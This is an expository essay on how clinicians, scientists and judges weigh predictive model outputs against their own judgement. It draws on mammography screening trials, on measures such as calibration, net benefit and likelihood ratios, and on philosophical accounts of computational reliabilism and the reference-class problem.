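# How people should weigh machine predictions against their own judgement

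## From a model's prediction to a person's decision

A predictive model uses recorded information about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a defendant will offend again. Many people who receive these estimates are experts who also judge the case themselves, so they must decide how much weight to give the model's estimate and their own judgement. Statisticians and clinical researchers study this problem with data from trials. Philosophers connect it with older questions about human sources, such as when to believe a witness and what to do when an equally competent colleague disagrees.

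A clinician may read a scan, judge it clear, and then see that a model trained on many similar scans has flagged disease. Her reading is an independent judgement, meaning one she formed before seeing the model's output. Neither her reading nor the flag determines whether she should order a biopsy, read the scan again or send the patient home.

Breast screening produces many such cases. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of them flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion about whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports that the AI system flagged 1,886 examinations that neither radiologist flagged. Radiologists recalled 86 of these women, and 19 of the 86 had cancer. Another 1,858 examinations had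 a single flag, from a radiologist. These led to 263 recalls and 9 cancers.

The radiologists acted on a colleague's lone flag about three times as often as on a lone flag from the software, and found half as many cancers by doing so. The share of recalled women who had cancer (22% for AI flags against 3.4% for radiologists' flags) exaggerates the difference, because people who recall only the most suspicious cases will find more disease among them. Counting cancers per flag avoids that distortion and still favours the software, with about 10 found per 1,000 lone AI flags against about 5 per 1,000 lone flags from a radiologist. Both figures are minimums, because the radiologists may have wrongly dismissed some cancers during discussion. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a trade-press report on the trial, the investigators still needed follow-up data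 to learn whether more of these missed cancers were among the AI flags or the radiologists' own.

### Prediction and decision

The same flags from the software could lead to different care for the women, depending on what the radiologists did with them. A prediction estimates how things are or will be, and someone still has to decide which of several possible actions to take. The glossary in *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* (2019) lists what is needed to get from the prediction to the decision: an action space (the options open to the decision-maker, such as treating and not treating), a utility function that puts numbers on the benefits, costs and risks, and a rule for choosing an option based on the prediction. A model trained only to predict disease supplies none of these, and clinicians often have them in mind without stating them.

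In *Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024), the philosophers Grote, Genin and Sullivan sort the threats to a model's reliability by the stage at which they arise. During development, a model may fit its training data closely and then fail on new cases, and no widely accepted theory explains when deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current image-reading software, will avoid this. After deployment, the cases may differ from the training data or change over time. People also have to fit the model into a setting that already has its own experts and standards of evidence, which often means combining the model's output with other evidence. Opacity makes all of this harder, because users cannot follow how the model gets from input to output.

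Even if the developers did everything right and the clinician's patients closely resemble those in the training data, she still has to reconcile her own reading of a scan as clear with the model's flag on it. Socio-technical accounts of reliability consider the people, the rules and the setting as well as the model. Grote and colleagues regard computational reliabilism as the front-runner among these accounts. It holds that a person may rely on an output given good evidence that the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can see how that process works.

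### Two readers of the same scans

Suppose 1,000 patients get the scan and 100 of them have the disease. The base rate, which doctors also call the prevalence, is then 10%. The clinician and the model each read all 1,000 scans.

| | Clinician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease: flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Patients with the disease: missed | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy patients: flagged | 90 | 90 |
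| Healthy patients: cleared | 810 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom a reader clears. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom a reader classifies correctly. Here the clinician classifies 890 of 1,000 patients correctly, and the model classifies 900 correctly.

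These numbers are invented, but published ones are similar. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a meta-analysis, reported a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 88% each for AI, compared with 77% and 80% for clinicians, though the underlying studies varied a good deal and lacked formal paired tests. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, reported that AI and radiologists had the same false-positive rate on mammograms, 10%, or a specificity of about 90%. A base rate of 10% suits patients whom a doctor has sent for a scan because something already seemed wrong. It would be far too high for breast screening, where ScreenTrustCAD found roughly four cancers per 1,000 women.

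Accuracy is the figure people quote most readily, but it is a poor guide when a disease is uncommon. Someone who cleared all 1,000 patients without looking at any scans would be right about 900 of them. That would match the model's accuracy and beat the clinician's, but it would miss every patient with the disease. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that outscoring a real model this way gets easier as the condition gets rarer.

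They also warn against misreading sensitivity and specificity. Both measure how often a reader is right among patients whose true condition is known, whereas a clinician who sees a flag needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. Calculating that probability requires the base rate and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a flag is if the patient has the disease than if she does not. The table also does not show whether the 10 patients the model misses are among the 20 the clinician misses, which makes a large difference to what the two can achieve together.

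Most models produce a probability, and someone chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so that about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability turn out to have it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women from a later period than the women in its development data. Its AUC, the usual measure of how well a model separates two groups, was about 0.91. This means that if one picked a woman with a malignant tumour and a woman with a benign one at random, ADNEX would give the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour about 91% of the time. Yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than the probabilities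 implied. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then have a probability above 1%, and a surgeon who took the numbers at face value would operate conservatively on all of them.

All these measures describe performance on a particular set of patients. Grote and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that the model gives the right label to a case drawn at random from a given distribution (in practice, a population of cases). Developers estimate it by holding back part of their data as a test set. If the set is large and nobody has used it to choose the model, the score on it will probably be close to the true accuracy, but only for cases from the same distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained and tested on. For example, when the virus behind COVID-19 mutated, many of its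 early symptoms lost their predictive value, and a model that relied on them would have become less accurate even though the model itself had not changed.

The accuracy of AI in mammography can vary widely from place to place. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI systems reading mammograms on their own, covering about 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.89, but the 95% prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.73 to 0.96, or from mediocre to excellent. They conclude that a screening programme cannot rely on the average and has to validate the software locally.

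### What a test score leaves open

Even if the hospital has done that, and the model's 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity hold for its own patients, the resulting decisions may still be poor, partly because some errors do more harm than others. Surgeons who use ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative surgery often take 10% as the threshold. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, this means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A woman with a 20% probability of malignancy would therefore get advanced surgery from some of them and conservative surgery from others, even if they all agreed on the prediction.

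The same arithmetic applies to the model and the clinician. If treating a healthy patient does one-ninth as much harm as treating a diseased patient does good, the model's 90 hits and 90 false alarms give 90 − 10 = 80 units of benefit per 1,000 patients, and the clinician's results give 70. Treating nobody or treating everybody yields zero. If the treatment is dangerous and a false alarm does as much harm as a hit does good, the model's benefit falls to zero and the clinician's to minus 10, so acting on her flags would be worse than treating nobody. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are the same in both scenarios. Van Calster and colleagues call this measure net benefit and express it per patient. They hold that good discrimination and calibration alone cannot show that anyone should use a model in practice.

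A second problem is that acting on a prediction about the future can change the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate and reserves the therapy for patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain little and turns away those who would have gained most, who die even sooner without it. The difference in survival between the two groups grows, so the model's AUC is at least as high as before, and anyone monitoring only AUC would judge the deployment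 a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated on historical data and stays well calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, it was useless for choosing treatments. If the doctors' choices had changed what happened to patients, the old probabilities would no longer fit. More data does not solve this problem. *From algorithms to action* (2022) explains that the problem is causal, because an ordinary outcome model predicts what happens under existing treatment habits, while the doctor needs to know what would happen under each option.

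The clinician with the flagged scan mostly avoids this problem, since a biopsy does not change whether the patient has the disease today. But finding the disease may not help the patient. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, give the example of very small adenomas (benign growths that can turn cancerous). Detecting more of them may prevent cancer, or it may only lead to unnecessary surgery.

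A model's effect on decisions also depends on the doctor using it. Most of the studies that Genin and Grote surveyed compared models' performance with doctors'. These comparisons reveal little about how a doctor will do with a model's help, because doctors weigh its output differently. Genin and Grote describe an experiment by Philipp Tschandl's group with dermatologists and a skin-cancer model. Less experienced dermatologists tended to accept advice that contradicted their first diagnosis even when they had been very confident, and they gained a lot from the model overall. Experienced ones usually switched only when they were unsure, and gained little. In the rare cases where they gave up a confident diagnosis, the change tended to be for the worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic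 reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

How advice is presented also matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. But the rate at which they resisted wrong advice fell from 92% to 35% when the advice came with a supporting citation. Differences between the questions may explain part of that drop, but probably not all of it.

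### The clinician, the scientist and the judge

Grote and colleagues use these three people as examples of who receives predictions, but their positions differ more than their shared problem suggests. The clinician generally knows things that the model does not, such as what the patient told her, earlier results, and how the patient looked in the consulting room. When the model flags a patient, she can check by ordering a biopsy. If she dismisses the flag, she finds out only later whether she was right, perhaps when a tumour appears a year or two afterwards. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a study of a programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram, found that in 23% of screen-detected cancers, one of the two had scored the mammogram as negative. Women whose examinations the radiologists had discussed and dismissed were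 more likely to have cancer later than women whom both had cleared without discussion. In the clinician's work, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, though doctors disagree about how much more, as the ADNEX thresholds show.

A scientist can usually test a model's prediction, for example that a certain compound will kill a bacterium. The hypothesis should then be judged by the result of the experiment, which takes work outside the model. Testing a false lead wastes time and materials. When the model ranks a good candidate too low, a laboratory may miss a discovery, and probably nobody will notice, because laboratories seldom test what they have already ruled out.

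When a judge sentences a defendant, she has the case file and has heard the defendant, but she can't run an experiment before deciding. Her decision also removes much of the evidence she could have learned from later. If she detains a defendant whom a model rated as high-risk, she will never learn whether that person would have offended if released. She could wrongly detain someone who would have done no harm, or release someone who then harms another person. Grote and colleagues note that people still disagree about how much, if at all, judges should rely on such risk estimates.

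## What justifies relying on a model whose workings are hidden

A radiologist who flags a scan can point to the shadow that worried her. A deep neural network flags a scan through millions of small calculations, and a printout of them would not help anyone check the result. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) describe two ways a person can fail to follow such a process. She may lack access to some of the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them as it goes, or she may have them all but not enough time to check them. Some opacity depends on a person's expertise, since an engineer who knows a computer's circuits could account for every step of a program that prints a greeting. But no one could do this for most scientific computing. If people had to follow the steps to be justified in believing a result, they could justifiably believe almost nothing that computers produce.

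Process reliabilism avoids this conclusion by holding that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. People were justified in trusting their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the view to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. In his sense, a reliable process can make mistakes as long as it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares it to a reliable espresso machine, where one good cup makes another more likely than a lucky cup from a bad machine would.

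Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations and named the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, took it into medicine and argued that opaque algorithms are less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars believe. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a reliable process produces a belief, the belief is justified.
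2. A process can be reliable even if nobody can follow its steps.
3. People can get good evidence that a model is reliable without following its steps.
4. So a person who has such evidence may believe what an opaque model outputs.

Eyesight shows that a process can be reliable without anyone following how it works. It is less clear that reliability alone is enough to justify the beliefs a process produces. Suppose a clinician downloads an untested app that happens to be excellent. A traditional reliabilist would count the beliefs she forms using it as justified, although she has no reason to think the app is any good. Durán and Formanek also require someone who cites a test as evidence that a model is reliable to be able to give reasons for trusting the test.

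This starts a chain, because the test may depend on biopsy results, which depend on the pathologists who read them. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. That is a gap in the theory, but it gives little reason to prefer the clinician's own reading to the model's, since her training and track record depend on the same pathology. Most of the dispute is about whether people can get good evidence of a model's reliability without seeing how it works.

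### Four kinds of evidence

Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. A hospital that wants to rely on the scan-reading model could look for each.

Verification means checking that the software correctly carries out its mathematical model. Engineers could confirm that the hospital's installation gives the same probability as the developer's for the same image, and that it doesn't crop the scans. But they couldn't confirm that the network implements a correct theory of the disease, because nobody has written one into it. A close fit to the training data doesn't guarantee anything either, since, as Grote and colleagues point out, a deep network can closely fit even pure noise.

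The justification therefore has to come mostly from validation, which means comparing the model's outputs with what turned out to be true. The hospital could run the model on its own patients' old scans, choosing ones that the developers never used and for which biopsies or later follow-up have settled the diagnosis. If those patients were the 1,000 in the earlier table, the model's sensitivity of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 94%.

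Robustness analysis originally meant comparing several models built on different assumptions. A result they all give is less likely to be an artefact of any one model. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of epidemic simulations, one that tracks individual people in Italy and one that divides the population into linked regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional simulation had 5% to 10% more of the population infected, which its builders traced to the assumption that people mix evenly.

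A hospital could train several networks of different designs and see whether they flag the same patients. But networks trained on the same scans may all make the same mistake, so the hospital would learn more by testing the model on scans from other machines and other hospitals.

A history of use includes failures. In *Beyond transparency*, a later chapter that extends the account to machine learning, Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested it poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent a software fault from causing harm. The hospital would want records of the scan-reading model's past flags and of what became of the patients. These records will be lopsided, because false alarms come to light much sooner than missed disease.

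A model that works well in one country may also do poorly in another. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. He adds that many of the claims made for it were exaggerated, so the American record may have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

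People use expert knowledge both when they build a model and when they judge its results. Radiologists could check that the disease labels in the training data came from biopsies and not from another doctor's opinion, and they could notice when the outputs make no medical sense. Durán describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. It was statistically accurate because hospitals treated those patients differently. Physicians still considered it unreliable because they had assumed that its scores compared patients under the same level of care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit could have sent home the people who needed care most.

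Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge on its own as a rather weak source of justification, because it can be idiosyncratic. Another difficulty arises when the expert will also use the model. If a radiologist approves of a model because its predictions usually match her own judgement, her approval is little help in the cases where they differ.

Neither paper offers a rule for weighing these kinds of evidence against each other. Durán writes that their weight depends on the context, and one of his examples shows how misleading the technical evidence can be. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it was right about 95% of the time, which is not what AUC measures. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned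 labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán denies that anyone could justifiably believe the network's outputs, because it has no connection to what researchers know about crime, and criminality is a social category. He also doubts that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If he is right about that, the network is unreliable. If it did stay accurate, a strict reliabilist would have to accept its outputs, and Durán would be rejecting them for some reason other than unreliability.

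### When the model changes the setting

A history of use and the approval of experts support relying on a model only if the field around it already has sound standards. Grote and colleagues object that introducing a model disrupts those standards. A court that uses risk estimates, for example, can't appeal to settled practice to show that it is using them properly. They suspect that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is meant to provide, a better understanding of how far people can rely on models.

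Durán's later chapter offers material for a reply. He adds public debate, testing and replication to the evidence for reliability, and illustrates this with BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The team behind the discovery largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory testing supported their belief in the drug.

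Here a new kind of model entered a field that already had ways to correct it. Pharmacology, like much of medicine, has laboratory tests and clinical trials that don't depend on the model. The objection is more serious when a decision prevents the evidence that would show it was wrong, as when a judge detains someone who would not have offended if released. It also grows more serious over time, even in a hospital. If radiologists start relying on the model to read scans, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that it works.

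### Reliable over which cases?

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 patients had their scans on the hospital's main scanner and 100 on a portable one. The model classifies 846 of the 900 correctly, or 94%, but only 54 of the 100. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. For a patient scanned on the portable machine, a clinician could put the model's reliability at 90% by counting all the cases, or at 54%, barely better than a coin toss, by counting only those from the portable scanner.

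Measuring reliability over too wide a range of cases also causes trouble. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a network fail badly, and a model that reads scans will also give a verdict on a picture of a cat. The model would probably be unreliable over all the images someone could feed it, but that is no reason for the hospital to stop using it on scans. Grote and colleagues report a proposal by Stefan Buijsman (2023) that a model need only be reliable over a local range of cases similar to the one at hand. The range must be large enough that a correct output is not an accident. Without such a minimum the idea is useless, because the range could contain only this patient. The model would then be either 100% or 0% reliable, and the clinician would have to know the diagnosis to tell which.

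This seems right, but it leaves the hospital with a trade-off between relevance and sample size. The 100 patients from the portable scanner are the most relevant comparison, but only about 10 of them would have the disease, which is too few to estimate sensitivity with any precision.

The range also depends on the model's verdict. Of the 1,000 patients, the model clears 820 and is right about 810 of them, or nearly 99%. It flags 180 and is right about only 90, or half. The model's 90% overall accuracy therefore does not justify a clinician in believing that a flagged patient has the disease, though the flag may well justify a biopsy. This is a reason to read the argument's conclusion as permission to use the output as evidence, and to believe it outright only in some cases.

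### Right by luck

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability is not enough, even over the right range. He describes a hospital that trains a model to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using positive images from one collection and negative images from another. The images of infected patients tend to have more space above the shoulders, and the model learns to use this difference. Even if the model is still accurate in practice, it correctly identifies a patient partly because of how she happened to be standing.

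He compares this to reading the time from a stopped clock. If the clock shows 8:14 and it happens to be 8:14, a person who looks at it has a true belief and a good reason for it, but she doesn't know the time, because her belief isn't safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. If she had looked a minute later, the clock would still have shown 8:14 and her belief would have been false.

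Researchers can test models for safety by altering their inputs. Vandenburgh cites work by DeGrave and colleagues, who made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from COVID-19 patients' X-rays. COVID-19 detection models did worse on these images.

Vandenburgh concludes that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Reliabilists reply that irrelevant features matter only if they make the model unreliable in practice. Part of this disagreement arises because Vandenburgh defines trust as treating an output as sufficient for belief. Very little medical decision-making meets that standard. A surgeon who chooses advanced surgery because ADNEX gives a 10% probability of malignancy doesn't know that the tumour is malignant, and thinks it probably isn't. Requiring knowledge would likewise be too strict for a clinician deciding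 on a biopsy.

Still, she may not be able to judge safety from a track record. A model that uses the space above the shoulders could work for years and then fail when a new technician positions patients differently. Reliabilists can accept this if they treat reliability as a disposition to be right across suitable cases, including ones that have not come up yet. Durán moved towards this view. He described the account as frequentist in an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, but in *Beyond transparency* he prefers a propensity view, on which a good record is evidence of reliability but does not constitute it.

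Safety also has a range problem, because someone has to decide which alternatives are close enough to count. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19. Where SARS is rare, its COVID-19 diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, they are all unsafe, even the correct ones, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS.

### Whether people need to see inside

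One could try to catch such faults by looking inside the model. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Anyone who learned this would stop relying on it to identify huskies photographed in snow. Some philosophers think the point is general. Duede, for instance, argues that opacity blocks the usual ways of checking both instruments and experts.

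Grote and colleagues summarise the best-known case on the other side, Krishnan's *Against interpretability* (2020), which holds that people can justify using a model without seeing how it works inside. Krishnan makes exceptions for scientific discovery, where a model's workings may suggest hypotheses, and for public trust, because people often believe they need to know a model's logic before they can trust it. Grote and colleagues doubt the exception for discovery, since scientists have to test a hypothesis outside the model wherever it came from.

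The tools for inspecting a model's workings are a further reason for caution. Most of them are models that estimate which parts of an input mattered. According to Grote and colleagues, these tools can disagree with each other, be plainly wrong, and be deliberately manipulated. A clinician who relied on one would need evidence that it was reliable, just as she would for the original model.

Even a correct explanation can mislead. Vandenburgh gives an example of a model that is supposed to report x from two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. Yet y enters the calculation, and an explanation tool could reasonably highlight it as a factor. Finding that a model uses an irrelevant feature therefore doesn't settle whether it is reliable, but it is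 a reason to investigate, for instance by testing the model on images that show only the feature or only the disease.

Critics also say that transparency requirements hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A radiologist can't describe everything her brain did with the image, and the reason she gives for her diagnosis may not be the real one. Grote and colleagues call this the double-standard problem and note that it remains in dispute. Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, and Peters denies that people and AI systems are equally opaque.

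Patients can justifiably rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't inspect, so hidden workings alone cannot disqualify a source. But there are good reasons to ask more of a machine. A colleague can question a radiologist about her reasons and hold her to them in the next case. People also know roughly what mistakes radiologists make, and know much less about what a network might be picking up. Because of these differences, a machine needs more testing from the outside, and its workings should be examined where the tools are good enough to guide those tests. The differences don't show that relying on an opaque model is unjustified when it has been thoroughly tested.

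### What the account leaves open

Being justified in believing a prediction is different from being entitled to act on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between epistemic and normative justification. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one common worry among their critics is that computational reliabilism is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

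The clinician who read a scan as clear also used a reliable process. She is trained, her colleagues vouch for her, and her track record is almost as good as the model's. Both she and the model could pass every test that Durán and Formanek propose and still disagree about this patient. Durán and Formanek's account would allow her to rely on either, but it gives no way to work out how much the model's flag should raise her estimate that the patient has the disease, or how much her own reading should lower it.

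## How strong a single prediction is as evidence

How far the model's flag should raise the clinician's estimate depends on the flag's likelihood ratio. The model flags 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the ratio is 9. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for fluid build-up in the brain, gives the ratio for a positive result as sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and for a negative result as (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. For this model, the negative ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

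Likelihood ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that she doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how evidence should change a probability, then takes a simple form:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 10%, a flag changes the odds from 1/9 to 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50%. This agrees with the table, where 90 of the 180 flagged patients have the disease. If the model clears the patient, the odds fall to 1/81, or a probability of about 1.2%. These figures leave out the clinician's own reading, which she can multiply in separately only if the two judgements are conditionally independent.

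At a base rate of 1%, the odds of disease start at 1/99 and a flag raises them to 1/11, a probability of about 8%. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease and the model flags 9 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. A flagged patient is therefore still probably healthy, although the flag is as strong evidence as before.

The hydrocephalus review notes that likelihood ratios are largely independent of how common a disease is, so clinicians can use them in different settings. But a ratio measured in one setting doesn't apply in another where the model makes more mistakes. Suppose specificity at the clinician's hospital is 80% instead of 90%, perhaps because an older scanner produces shadows that the model misclassifies as disease. This doubles the false alarm rate, which halves the strength of the evidence. The likelihood ratio is now 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, so a flag raises a 10% base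 rate to only about 33%.

People often get this arithmetic wrong, even in print. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, a meta-analysis of AI tests for a parasitic infection, found a positive likelihood ratio of 7.6 and said that a positive test makes infection 7–8 times more likely. The odds do rise that much, but in the paper's own example the probability rises from 20% to 66%, just over three times as high.

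*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected base rates, to varying degrees, when they interpreted test results in written scenarios. In one scenario, the patient had a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, before being tested. A positive CT scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity raises that chance to only about 15%. The scenarios involved ordinary tests, but a surgeon who neglects the base rate when reading a scan will probably also neglect it when a model gives an alert. In unselected emergency patients, 40% to 50% of the alerts from software that looks for bleeding in the brain are false, according to *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*.

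### Which past cases to count

The ratio of 9 is an average over all 1,000 patients. In the earlier example, 900 of them had their scans on the main scanner and 100 on a portable one, where the model did much worse. Suppose its errors were divided like this:

| | Main scanner | Portable scanner | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 82 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 46 of 810 | 44 of 90 | 90 of 900 |
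| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 16 | 1.6 | 9 |
| Probability of disease after a flag | 64% | 15% | 50% |

A flag is strong evidence of disease on one scanner but almost worthless on the portable one. Few of the portable scanner's patients had the disease, but that hardly affects this conclusion, because the model flags nearly half of the healthy patients. Even if it flagged every diseased patient, it would be only about twice as likely to flag a diseased patient as a healthy one.

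The scanner is only one way to group patients. The same woman may also be over 70, a smoker and a patient at a rural clinic, and the model may perform differently in each group. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who described it in 1949, proposed using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* applies his rule to Eric, a patient with jaundice. If no narrower statistics were available, Eric's probability of hepatitis would be the frequency of hepatitis among all jaundiced patients. The rule does not help a hospital choose between its figures for portable scans and its figures for women over 70 if it has none for women over 70 with portable scans.

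*Reviving Frequentism* (2021) separates the metaphysical question of whether a correct reference class exists from the epistemological question of how to find it. It cites Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that people construct probabilities with models, so there is no real problem to solve. That may settle the metaphysical question, but the clinician still has to decide which statistics to use.

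The choices made in building a model can make a large difference to its prediction for one person. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, built models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant. They varied such things as the statistical method, the definition of tumour size and the hospital that supplied the training data, which gave 594 variations. They trained each variation on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 women. On average the models separated malignant from benign tumours very well, with an AUC of about 0.92. But even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one woman they spanned 99. If surgery were recommended above a threshold of 10%, an average of 11%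 of the models would lead to a different recommendation from the majority.

Larger samples reduced the spread among models built in the same way from 22 points to 4, but barely affected the spread from differences in method and hospital. The larger samples were synthetic, though results from the real patients were similar. A hospital that checked calibration on its own patients could probably rule out some of the 59,400 models, which would reduce the spread it faced.

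Two well-calibrated models can give the same woman estimates of 5% and 30%, because each groups her with different patients. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes this kind of disagreement, which machine-learning researchers call predictive multiplicity, as closely related to the reference-class problem. A model can improve decisions across many patients without giving a stable estimate for each one, so Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that hospitals should stop using such models. But a clinician should expect that a little more information about the patient could change the estimate a lot.

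A prediction also tends to be weaker evidence outside the developers' own data. *Diagnostic accuracy of CT-based radiomics for predicting occult lymph node metastasis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers models that predict hidden spread of early lung cancer to the lymph nodes. From a starting probability of 50%, a positive result raised the probability of spread to 79% in internal validation and 74% in external validation. A negative result lowered it to 16% internally and 27% externally. Negative results lost more of their value as evidence than positive ones did, with the negative likelihood ratio roughly doubling from 0.19 to 0.37.

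The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used, is a more extreme case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an external evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all inpatients. Because it flagged only 33% of the sepsis patients, an alert made sepsis only about 1.8 times as probable as it was for the average inpatient. The absence of an alert lowered the probability by less than a fifth.

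A clinician can't work out a new ratio for every patient, but she can look for signs that a patient differs from those in the validation study. The scan may show an implant or the effects of earlier surgery, or the patient may be a child when everyone in the study was an adult. In such cases she should treat both a flag and a clearance as weaker evidence than usual. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that software could withhold a prediction when it has data on too few similar patients, for example an effective sample of fewer than 10. Many systems don't do this. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complains in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*.

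### Flags, risk scores and stated confidence

A yes/no flag doesn't show how far a patient's risk score was above the threshold. Suppose the model gave 100 of the 180 flagged patients a probability of 20% and the other 80 a probability of 87.5%. If it is well calibrated, 20 patients in the first group and 70 in the second have the disease, which gives the same 90 hits and 90 false alarms as before. A clinician who sees only the flag should put the probability at 50% for all of them. If she also sees the risk score, she can use a likelihood ratio of 2.25 for patients in the first group and 63 for those in the second.

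This loss of information can affect decisions about life and death. *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty* (Birch, 2023) discusses patients who do not outwardly respond after a brain injury, but whose brain activity suggests that they are following commands. In a 2019 study by Claassen's group, a classifier predicted from a recording of each patient's brain activity which command staff had given. The researchers counted a patient as responding if guessing would do at least as well as the classifier less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). They counted 16 of 104 patients as responding and thought that about five of those results were flukes. A family can't infer from this that their relative's result has a 5 in 16 chance of being a fluke, because the evidence may be very strong for one patient and weak for another.

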